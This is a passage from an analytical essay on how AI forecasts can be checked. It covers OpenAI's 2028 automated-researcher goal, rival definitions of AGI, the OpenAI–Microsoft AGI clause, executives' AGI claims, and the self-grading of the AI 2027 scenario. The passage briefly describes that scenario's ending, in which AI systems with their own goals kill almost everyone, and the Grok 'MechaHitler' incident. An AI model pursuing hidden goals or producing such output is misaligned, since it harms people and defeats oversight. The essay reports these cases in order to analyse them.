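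Because OpenAI published its figures, other people can apply their own tests, although OpenAI is still not an impartial judge. Anyone can compare the 35% with the word "autonomously" and reach a different verdict from OpenAI's, which would have been impossible if the company had only announced success. Outsiders still can't recheck the underlying conversations, and publishing more averages would not change that.

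METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems, examined internal evidence at Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it, though that is still better than trusting the company being assessed.

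Gear Live suggested ignoring the internal metrics and watching whether better models arrive faster than before. Everyone can see that result, but faster releases could also come from more chips, more staff or less testing before release.

### Making the March 2028 target checkable

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was making "strong progress" towards the automated AI researcher. It has more than a year left to define that goal, and its descriptions already differ. In 2025, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, the goal was a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". That month in 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision". The two descriptions are compatible if supervision means that a person approves the plan and reads the results. If it means that a person corrects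 the system every few hours, OpenAI could declare success with something much like the present intern.

OpenAI first needs to specify how much help the system may have. It also needs to decide who chooses the research question. Kahn understood the 2028 system as one that could set its own questions, but "delivering on" a project suggests that somebody else assigns it. A system might be excellent at assigned projects but poor at deciding which projects are worth doing, and OpenAI's interviewees still complained about agents' research judgement in November.

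A written version of the target might read as follows. By 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system will complete at least 20 of 40 research projects that would each take a skilled researcher about three months. An outsider picks the projects at random from those that OpenAI's teams plan to do. The system gets a one-page brief, one attempt, a stated computing budget and no further help. Human researchers do another 40 projects from the same list, and outside judges grade all 80 without knowing which ones the system did.

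Each part of that wording specifies something the intern goal left open. Choosing projects at random prevents researchers from giving the system only projects it does well. The human group shows how often people succeed at the same kind of work, which OpenAI has never reported for interns. People other than the system's developers should make the three-month estimate before the work starts, because a project often looks longer or shorter once someone has finished it.

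Forty projects is a small sample, but three-month projects take a lot of resources to run and judge. If the system's true success rate were exactly 50%, the measured rate would usually fall between 35% and 65%. OpenAI should therefore publish the count and the uncertainty along with the verdict, and say in advance what it will conclude from a result near the threshold.

The judges need access to confidential work, so they would have to keep the details secret and publish only their grades and reasons. Some of the judges should be sceptics. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an outside evaluation from August 2026, reached a tentative negative result, and its authors acknowledged that their known views could influence their research. They recruited some collaborators who disagreed with them and hoped to put "adversarial collaborators" on the core team next time. OpenAI could likewise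 recruit people who doubt its claims.

Any test that OpenAI writes now may be a poor measure by 2028. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI already revised its method between September and November, and rightly disclosed the change. For the 2028 goal, it could also keep reporting results under the old method for a while, so that readers can see how much of any jump comes from the new method.

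OpenAI should also state its probability of meeting the March 2028 goal and update it on fixed dates. It could honestly report "strong progress" whether its researchers thought the chance was 30% or 90%. In November, it gave no date for its next report.

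## Dates for AGI without an agreed definition

OpenAI's goal for 2028 describes a job that people do, but many forecasters instead give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whether they are right can depend entirely on whose definition they use. For example, the forecast "AGI by the end of 2026" would be correct according to one Google vice president, who thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The research firm Forrester announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. But experts surveyed that spring, using a much stricter definition, expected it around 2050. Forecasters who never chose a definition can pick any of these definitions after the deadline, and so can their critics.

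### Definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. The definition doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that beat everyone at desk jobs might still not qualify. It also doesn't limit how much a system can cost.

OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized both definitions in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also asked which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what tasks, and with what tools.

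A much more precise definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts and people with strong forecasting records for predictions. For LEAP, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

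- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

This test is demanding because a system can fail it on a single occupation. A system that beat the 90th-percentile lawyer on only 85% of legal tasks would fail, however well it did in other occupations. The institute also fixed the human standard at its 2025 level, so it doesn't rise as professionals get better with AI's help.

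The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The forecasters with strong records also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees, or agrees only after 2100. For a single forecaster with these views, the overall chance would be 40% (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. This is a rough guide, because each published figure is the median of many people's answers.

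Even this definition is somewhat ambiguous. A footnote in the same publication describes the threshold as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, and the footnote leaves out the cost limit. Panelists also have to forecast other panelists' answers, which could lag behind what AI can do.

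Other forecasters have relied on a named judge or on specific tests. An earlier tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's best forecasters gave a 1% chance of this happening by 2030 and a 20.5% chance by 2050. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a list of tests for its question on "weakly general" AI.

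Anthropic has avoided the term "AGI". It predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 and listed abilities, such as matching Nobel Prize winners' intellect in most disciplines and working through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. A reader quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* complained that this sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, but commits Anthropic only to tasks that a laureate could finish in that time. Critics can also make such a forecast harder to check. Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) listed it as "AGI by early 2027" and left out the abilities.

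### The AGI terms in OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected how much OpenAI would owe Microsoft, its largest early investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

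OpenAI's charter defined AGI too loosely to settle when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024, The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

The numerical threshold in this test measures business success. Competition could keep profits low even if a system outperformed most workers, while a much narrower system might make large profits from advertising. The test is also open to dispute because a system could have the "ability to generate" profits without having earned them.

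In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025), which announced the change, didn't name the panelists or publish the definition they would apply. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, so a declaration of AGI would have less effect than before.

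The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, which does not mention AGI. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

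Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are very probably right, although they had read only a summary, not the contract. In late July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again", but the change it described matches the April terms.

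OpenAI published new operating principles in April. AGI appears in them twice, compared with 12 times in the 2018 charter, Digital Today reported, citing Business Insider. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI now asks society to deal with "each successive level of AI capability" instead.

| Definition | What the system must do | Who decides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not stated | OpenAI has not officially declared it |
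| Reported OpenAI–Microsoft terms, 2023 | Be able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Not reported | No longer in use |
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms, October 2025 | Not published | OpenAI, then an expert panel | OpenAI made no declaration before the terms changed |
| OpenAI–Microsoft terms, April 2026 | No AGI test | Nobody | Payments run through 2030, the license through 2032 |
| LEAP, 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks, at limited cost | A majority of the panel | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

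### Elon Musk's moving deadline

Elon Musk, whose AI company makes the Grok models, has given several dates. In April 2024 he told the Norwegian fund manager Nicolai Tangen that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. The shorter forecast failed, and the website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists "AI smarter than any human by end of 2025" as missed.

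According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), Musk was talking about AGI by 2026 in October 2025 and gave Grok 5, his company's next model, a 10% chance of reaching it. The scorecard reports that by March 2026 he was forecasting AGI by the end of that year and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2027.

Intelligibberish said that Musk "simply pushes the timeline forward twelve months" each January. That is a little unfair, since his 2024 forecast allowed for AGI as late as 2026. He also gave Grok 5 a 10% chance of reaching AGI, rather than promising that it would. If the model falls short, that forecast will have a very good Brier score of 0.01.

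A forecaster who keeps saying "next year" without admitting the earlier misses will seem to have been right whenever AGI arrives, because people will remember the last forecast. Suppose someone says every January that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving that year, and it arrives in the fifth year. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the four misses score 0.49 each and the hit scores 0.09. The average is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

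A forecaster could sincerely say every January that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving within a year. If that figure were right each time, four misses in a row would have less than a 1% chance (0.3⁴), so the forecaster should have lost confidence in it well before the fifth January.

Musk's current deadline for AGI is the end of December 2026, and whether his prediction counts as correct could depend on the definition used. In 2024 his test was AI smarter than the smartest human. If he now claims success because other executives say AGI is here, he will have replaced that test with an easier one.

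### "AGI 2027" in the State of AI Report

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, publishes an annual review of the field in which he makes predictions and later grades them (Benaich, *The State of AI Report 2026*, 2026). The ninth edition, released on 8 October, has nine predictions. Eight describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. The ninth prediction consists only of "AGI 2027" (State of AI Report, *AI predictions for 2027*, 2026).

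The State of AI Report (2026) is unusually open about its record on other predictions. Its accuracy page says each prediction will have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". The report grades its own predictions, gives a reason for every verdict, and advises readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". It graded the ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partials and three misses.

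| Prediction made in 2025 | Grade | Reason given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A major lab returns to releasing open models to win over the US administration | Hit | Poolside and Nvidia released open models; Reflection committed to doing so |
| A Chinese lab tops a major leaderboard | Hit | Kimi K3 came first on Arena's web development board in July |
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | Several groups reported discoveries, but experts did not broadly agree on their significance |
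| An AI-driven cyberattack triggers the first emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security | Partial | AI risks reached the UN Security Council, but no triggering attack was established |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins major praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it; broader praise was unproven |
| Opposition to data centers sways some US elections in 2026 | Partial | It became a campaign issue, but the November elections had not taken place |
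| The Supreme Court strikes down an order by President Trump banning state AI laws | Partial | Trump signed an order targeting such laws, but there was no matching ruling |
| A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales through AI agents, and spending on agent advertising reaches $5 billion | Miss | No evidence established either figure |
| A game generated by AI in real time becomes the most watched on Twitch | Miss | The top five were all conventional games |
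| "AI neutrality" becomes a foreign policy doctrine | Miss | No such doctrine was established |

Some of these grades look generous. The cyberattack prediction was mainly that an attack would trigger an emergency debate, and the authors found no such attack. The reason given for the first hit lists companies that released open models but doesn't show that they wanted to please the administration. Half of the 2025 predictions got a partial, compared with 8 of the 59 from earlier years. Counting only full hits, 2025 was the publication's worst year, at 20%. With half credit for partials, it scored 45%, slightly better than 2018.

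The publication also has a stated rule against editing a prediction's wording after it appears, but it reworded at least one. That prediction, from 2023, counts as a hit if a large AI company "acquires or builds" a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note in the scorecard, the 2024 edition "broadened" the prediction to that wording, and the evidence for the hit is mainly about companies building chips. The note lets readers find the change, and one changed verdict makes little difference to a record of 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

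"AGI 2027" has a deadline but no threshold for what counts as AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), assessed how easily someone could check nine predictions with public information. He rated four easy, two moderately difficult and two hard. He called the ninth, "AGI 2027", impossible to grade because in a year some people will say AGI is here, others will say it is far off, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong. By contrast, he thought the failed retail prediction was useful because its 5% threshold showed that shopping by AI agents had begun but was still small.

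Lee also considered two defenses. The prediction may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth year than a serious measurement. And since people disagree about what AGI means, leaving it undefined might be more honest than choosing a definition that decides the result. The first defense is weaker because the publication lists "AGI 2027" with the other open forecasts it plans to grade. The second is weaker because a forecast can be checked even if not everyone accepts its definition. Benaich could publish a definition before 2027 starts and note that he added it after making the prediction.

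Without an agreed definition of AGI, even calling a prediction a "partial" would be hard to justify. The publication defines a partial as a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", and "AGI 2027" specifies no condition except the date.

### Who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has twice declared that AGI has arrived, giving different grounds each time and no definition. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that in March he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company. On an earnings call in August, he described the AGI milestone as senseless and said AGI was already here for certain tasks. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "AGI has arrived"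 and noted how many Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to train the model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more careful. He ended a briefing on Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", but called this his personal belief and left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Brockman cited Astra's skill at using a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The foundation that runs the benchmark saw meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

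Sam Altman has gone back and forth on whether AGI has arrived. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", as quoted in Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. Shortly before Astra's launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast but added that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

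Unlike these executives, Forrester had published its criteria in advance. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* scored Astra against the firm's August 2025 definition, which requires software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. The firm had predicted four stages, with the first arriving between 2026 and 2030, and it concluded that Astra had reached that first stage.

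This test was fairer than one written after the launch, but it was also easy. Forrester's first stage requires a system to work within one specific domain under close supervision, which is a modest reading of "general". Forrester admits that Astra's learning disappears at the end of a session and that its ability to collaborate is "the thin leg". Forrester also says the stage came a year earlier than anybody thought possible, although its own predicted range included 2026.

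Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, uses a different test. He separates how general a system is from how capable it is, as Musser explained in September in Scientific American, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By that standard, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already announced AGI in 2023.

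The people who denied that AGI had arrived also used different tests. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His test is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter, which covers only economically valuable work. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first worked under the AGI label, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Ben Goertzel, another of them, said Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do, and that it lacked a creative spark.

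The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and by his own count 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts too. It said he helped write one definition of AGI and then used ten requirements in a bet, some of them closer to superintelligence. The terms of the bet are public, so this was not an unannounced change. But his forecast of "no AGI" is also ambiguous if he uses two tests and doesn't say which one counts.

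### Self-interest and vagueness

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the confusion benefits the companies. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argued that definitions of AGI mostly suit the "economic arrangements" of those who say they are building it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. Their examples include the $100 billion threshold and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition".

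Much of the record supports them. The reported profit test defined AGI by the returns due to investors. Huang's September announcement was about a model trained on the chips he sells. Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a guidance session. Walsh made a similar point about OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. In his view, it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Brockman's announcement came four months after the new contract had ended any effect that declaring AGI would have on payments to Microsoft.

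Other facts fit the self-interest theory less well. Under the earlier agreements, OpenAI could have gained financially from declaring AGI, because Microsoft would have lost rights and revenue. OpenAI never did so, though the profit test and later the panel would have made a declaration hard to sustain. Altman also played AGI down while his company was raising money on its promise. At the DealBook Summit in December 2024, he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", as The Verge Today quotes him. Playing AGI down could also be self-interested, since a less important AGI is easier to declare. But if self-interest explains both praising AGI and dismissing it, neither is good evidence for the theory.

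Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why Bach and Norvig disagree, or why academics with nothing to sell don't share a definition. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a simpler explanation, that any vague target looks sharp from far away and blurred up close. In 2018 no system came close to meeting any of the definitions, so it made no practical difference whether "most economically valuable work" included plumbing. AI then improved unevenly, and systems met some definitions years before others.

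The contract history fits this explanation well. Two companies with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake tried a profit threshold, then a panel, and then dropped the term for calendar dates. Similarly, Musser writes that when programs earlier beat people at chess and Go, the field redefined the boundary between machines and humans to keep them apart. Even the Forecasting Research Institute described its own careful definition in two different ways.

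Irving's explanation accounts less well for who picks which definition, and when. Agüera y Arcas has used the same criterion since 2023, and Forrester kept to the one it had published 13 months earlier, but Huang changed his grounds twice in six months. Vagueness probably explains why so many answers to the question are defensible, and self-interest probably explains why some executives choose the answer that suits their company at the time. Blurring is also a matter of degree. LEAP's percentages and cost limit would still rule out most of the claims made in September 2026, however close the technology gets.

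## AI 2027, a scenario graded by its own authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from 2025 until its AI systems are far more capable than people. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The team called the scenario its "best guess" and said its goal was predictive accuracy. Unlike the State of AI Report's similarly named "AGI 2027", which contains nothing measurable, the scenario makes so many dated claims that the team had to devise a way to combine the results.

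In the story, AI agents are clumsy in 2025 and begin to speed up AI research in 2026. By early 2027 they are close to doing all of OpenBrain's coding. Over the rest of that year they improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design that works.

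In February 2026 and again in August, the authors graded the scenario against events. They have also changed their forecasts several times, and some newspapers reported one change as a retreat from 2027.

### The year in the title

None of the published forecasts behind the scenario had 2027 as its overall median. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement released with the scenario, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

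| Forecaster | Median from two models | Overall median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 and 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Three forecasters at FutureSearch | 2032 (one model only) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

The overall figures account for factors the models left out, such as geopolitics. Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff was 2028. For most of the team, 2027 was roughly the mode, the single most likely year.

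In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why events in the scenario happen earlier than the team forecast. When the team began writing, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast. His median was later by the time they published, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

Readers could easily miss the difference between the modal year and the medians. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, summarized the plot as what "we think" will happen, including coding agents becoming good enough in 2027. On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and the medians were somewhat later. The note did not redefine the forecast, because the supplement had shown later medians since April. But it came almost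 eight months late, and far more people read a front page than a supplement.

The authors never expected every detail to come true. Lifland said they had forced themselves to be specific even where each possibility was unlikely, and recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the AI systems acquire in the story. Counting the details that came true would therefore be a poor test of the forecast, and the authors chose to assess the pace of progress it predicted.

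### The pace-of-progress multiplier

The AI Futures Project, the organization behind the scenario, published its first results on 12 February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if events keep up with the scenario, 0.5 if they move half as fast and 2 if twice as fast.

For a single indicator, the multiplier is the time a change took in the story divided by the time it took in reality. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the story, its valuation reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. In reality, it had reached that figure by October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33. Because the interval is so short, small changes affect the result a lot. If the story had put the valuation in July, the multiplier would have been 0.5.

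Where AI 2027 predicts a level for a certain date, dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives a multiplier for the pace of progress. AI 2027 predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the multiplier is about 0.19. But OpenAI was taking in about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

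The grading compares OpenBrain, which is fictional, with OpenAI on revenue and valuation and with an Anthropic model on SWE-bench. Using the best result from any company on each measure is a natural reading of "the leading company", but it slightly favors the scenario because no single company has to lead on every measure.

The authors then used the multiplier to revise their dates. In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence takes up all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending after about 33. At 65% of the predicted pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they pushed the estimate back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

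### Three averages for the same predictions

In February, the authors' headline estimate was that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The results differ mainly because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The mean over all 15 was 75%, so if those seven averaged 95%, the other eight averaged only about 58%. Averaging by category stops the seven from dominating the result.

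The choice of method affects the dates. At 84% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to mid-2028, ending a year earlier than it does at 65%. The authors said in a footnote that they were more confident about how fast computing power would grow than about what AI could do with it. That is a good reason to average by category, but their case would be stronger if they had chosen the method before seeing the results. They did put the least flattering of the three numbers in the headline.

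The time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, also received two grades. The authors used METR's revised measure. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical path from their April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. But a graph they shared in 2025 mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve. An outside critic had pointed out that the graph did not match the model, and the authors paid the critic $500 for finding this and other mistakes.

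Both grades are useful, but 0.66 is the fairer one for a track record. It measures how well the authors' public prediction did, because readers in 2025 saw the graph and could not have known about the other curve. The 1.04 measures how well the model did.

The worst result was for "uplift", the authors' term for how many times faster a company's AI software research goes because of AI. One critic noted that uplift had reached only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point, and objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction.

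The authors replied to a similar comment that their starting point had been wrong. When they published the scenario, METR had not yet released the results of its randomized trial, in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. According to the AI Futures Project, uplift in late 2025 was about where the authors had thought it was at the start of the year, which "arguably" made the grade too harsh.

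An invented example shows why. Suppose the authors believed that uplift was 1.1 in early 2025 and predicted 1.3 by December, but it actually rose from 1.0 to 1.1. Measured from their starting estimate, there was no progress, even though the actual gain of 0.1 was half the predicted 0.2. The harsher grade is the right one for the forecast, because a wrong belief about the present is part of the error, but it's a poor guide to how fast uplift will grow from now on.

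### The predictions in words

The authors judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that agents would be able to order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet but would struggle to attract users, and that coding agents would start working more like employees. Both predictions look right.

Some of their verdicts required interpretation. The story has coding agents taking instructions through Slack or Teams, two workplace chat programs. The authors saw little use of either but judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because agents were working more independently. They had also predicted that chatbots would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The scenario had excluded incidents that users provoked, and the authors could not decide whether this one counted,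 because users had provoked it only in part. The exclusion was in the original footnotes, so it was not added in response to the incident.

The authors also recorded a clear error in imagining OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, when the leading American companies were at most two months apart. A reader asked which company they thought was ahead, and complained that they had predicted companies would update models "frequently" without defining the word. Predictions that use such vague words are hard to grade, even for someone trying to be strict.

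*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, was at least as generous as the authors' own grading. It found the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated", put progress about one month behind the story, and treated every prediction for August as essentially fulfilled by the end of September. However, the best SWE-bench score was still 81% at the end of 2025, below the 85% predicted in the scenario for the middle of the year.

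### The August 2026 regrading

Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put reality at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase was probably real, since AI companies' revenue, for example, had overtaken the scenario's, but the authors had also changed what they were grading.

They dropped old predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing power for late 2025. They left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget because they lacked data. They also replaced a single estimate of uplift with separate estimates for public models and for models that companies use internally.

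Removing the old benchmark predictions raises the overall score, because it drops one of the scenario's worst results, the 0.19 on SWE-bench. Removing the computing predictions probably lowers it, because most of them had been on pace. So the new list doesn't obviously favor the authors, but nobody can read the rise from 65% as purely a measure of faster progress. To separate faster progress from the change in predictions, someone would have to grade both lists with the same data.

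Dropping the old predictions makes sense for the multiplier's main use, which is to estimate how fast AI is moving now, because a benchmark target from mid-2025 is little help in estimating that. But a record of how well the authors forecast should keep every prediction, because old misses still count. The August range is therefore a better estimate of current speed than the February figure, but a worse measure of the authors' forecasting accuracy.

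AI 2027 was most wrong about public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI. The authors had expected it to rise, but it had not. AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, so they wondered if they should have chosen a better measure. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than their impressions. One author agreed that someone with no other information should believe the survey.

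The authors also considered whether they should have left the measure out, because public attention does not make AI more capable. That is a reasonable point about estimating the speed of progress, and they could have made it in April 2025. They kept the miss in the results and stated their doubt, so readers could judge it for themselves.

The authors thought the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", matched events well, and the one on mid-2026 was more of a miss. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the authors saw no sign of this.

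### Changing milestones and conditions

The authors' best-known forecasts concern more than one event. In December 2025 they replaced their model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which made an "automated coder" the first milestone instead of the superhuman coder. They later put more emphasis on two further stages.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Main use in the forecasts |
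|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Run as 30 times the engineering staff, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of the computing budget | April 2025 |
| Automated coder | Replace a company's entire coding staff | From December 2025 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replace all human AI researchers, with judgement about research as good as the best human's | November 2026 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The authors' meaning of "AGI" |

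An automated coder is easier to achieve than a superhuman coder. It only has to match the output of the existing staff, while a superhuman coder has to match 30 times the staff at 30 times the speed, which on paper is 900 times the output of a team of the best engineers. The authors called the older milestone, the superhuman coder, "somewhat stronger". With Lifland's settings, the December model's median was late 2030 for the automated coder and 2032 for the superhuman coder. Comparing the April 2025 date for the superhuman coder with the December date for the automated coder therefore understates how far the forecast slipped by more than a year.

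The authors reduced this risk by also using the new model to forecast the superhuman coder. With every setting at its median, the simpler version of the old model predicted January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how the time horizon was assumed to grow. The new model predicted December 2031. The authors attributed about two years of the five-year gap to AI speeding up AI research less than they had previously modeled in the period before coding is fully automated. Part of that change came from fixing a programming bug. They attributed about one year to slower growth in computing power and staff, about another year to a shortage of computing power for experiments, and the rest to revised estimates of other quantities.

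They said that better modeling had changed their views more than new evidence had. So they moved their dates later mostly because the April 2025 model had been wrong when they published it, and only partly because AI had progressed more slowly than they expected.

The forecasts give a date and a threshold for each coder, but no test that an outsider could run to check whether the threshold has been met. By April 2026 the authors were describing the automated coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Companies do not face that choice, and a reader asked how anyone would know when that point had been reached.

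In August 2026 the authors also decided that their forecasts would now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. They admitted that their earlier documents had implied an allowance for such delays, while some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. The chart in the April 2025 supplement had already assumed no government or self-imposed slowdown.

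A conditional forecast can be more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, but it is harder to score. If companies pause for six months and the milestone comes a year late, the authors could say that the condition had failed, and nobody could show what would have happened without the pause. They could limit this by stating how long a pause has to last before the forecast no longer counts.

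### How newspapers compared the dates

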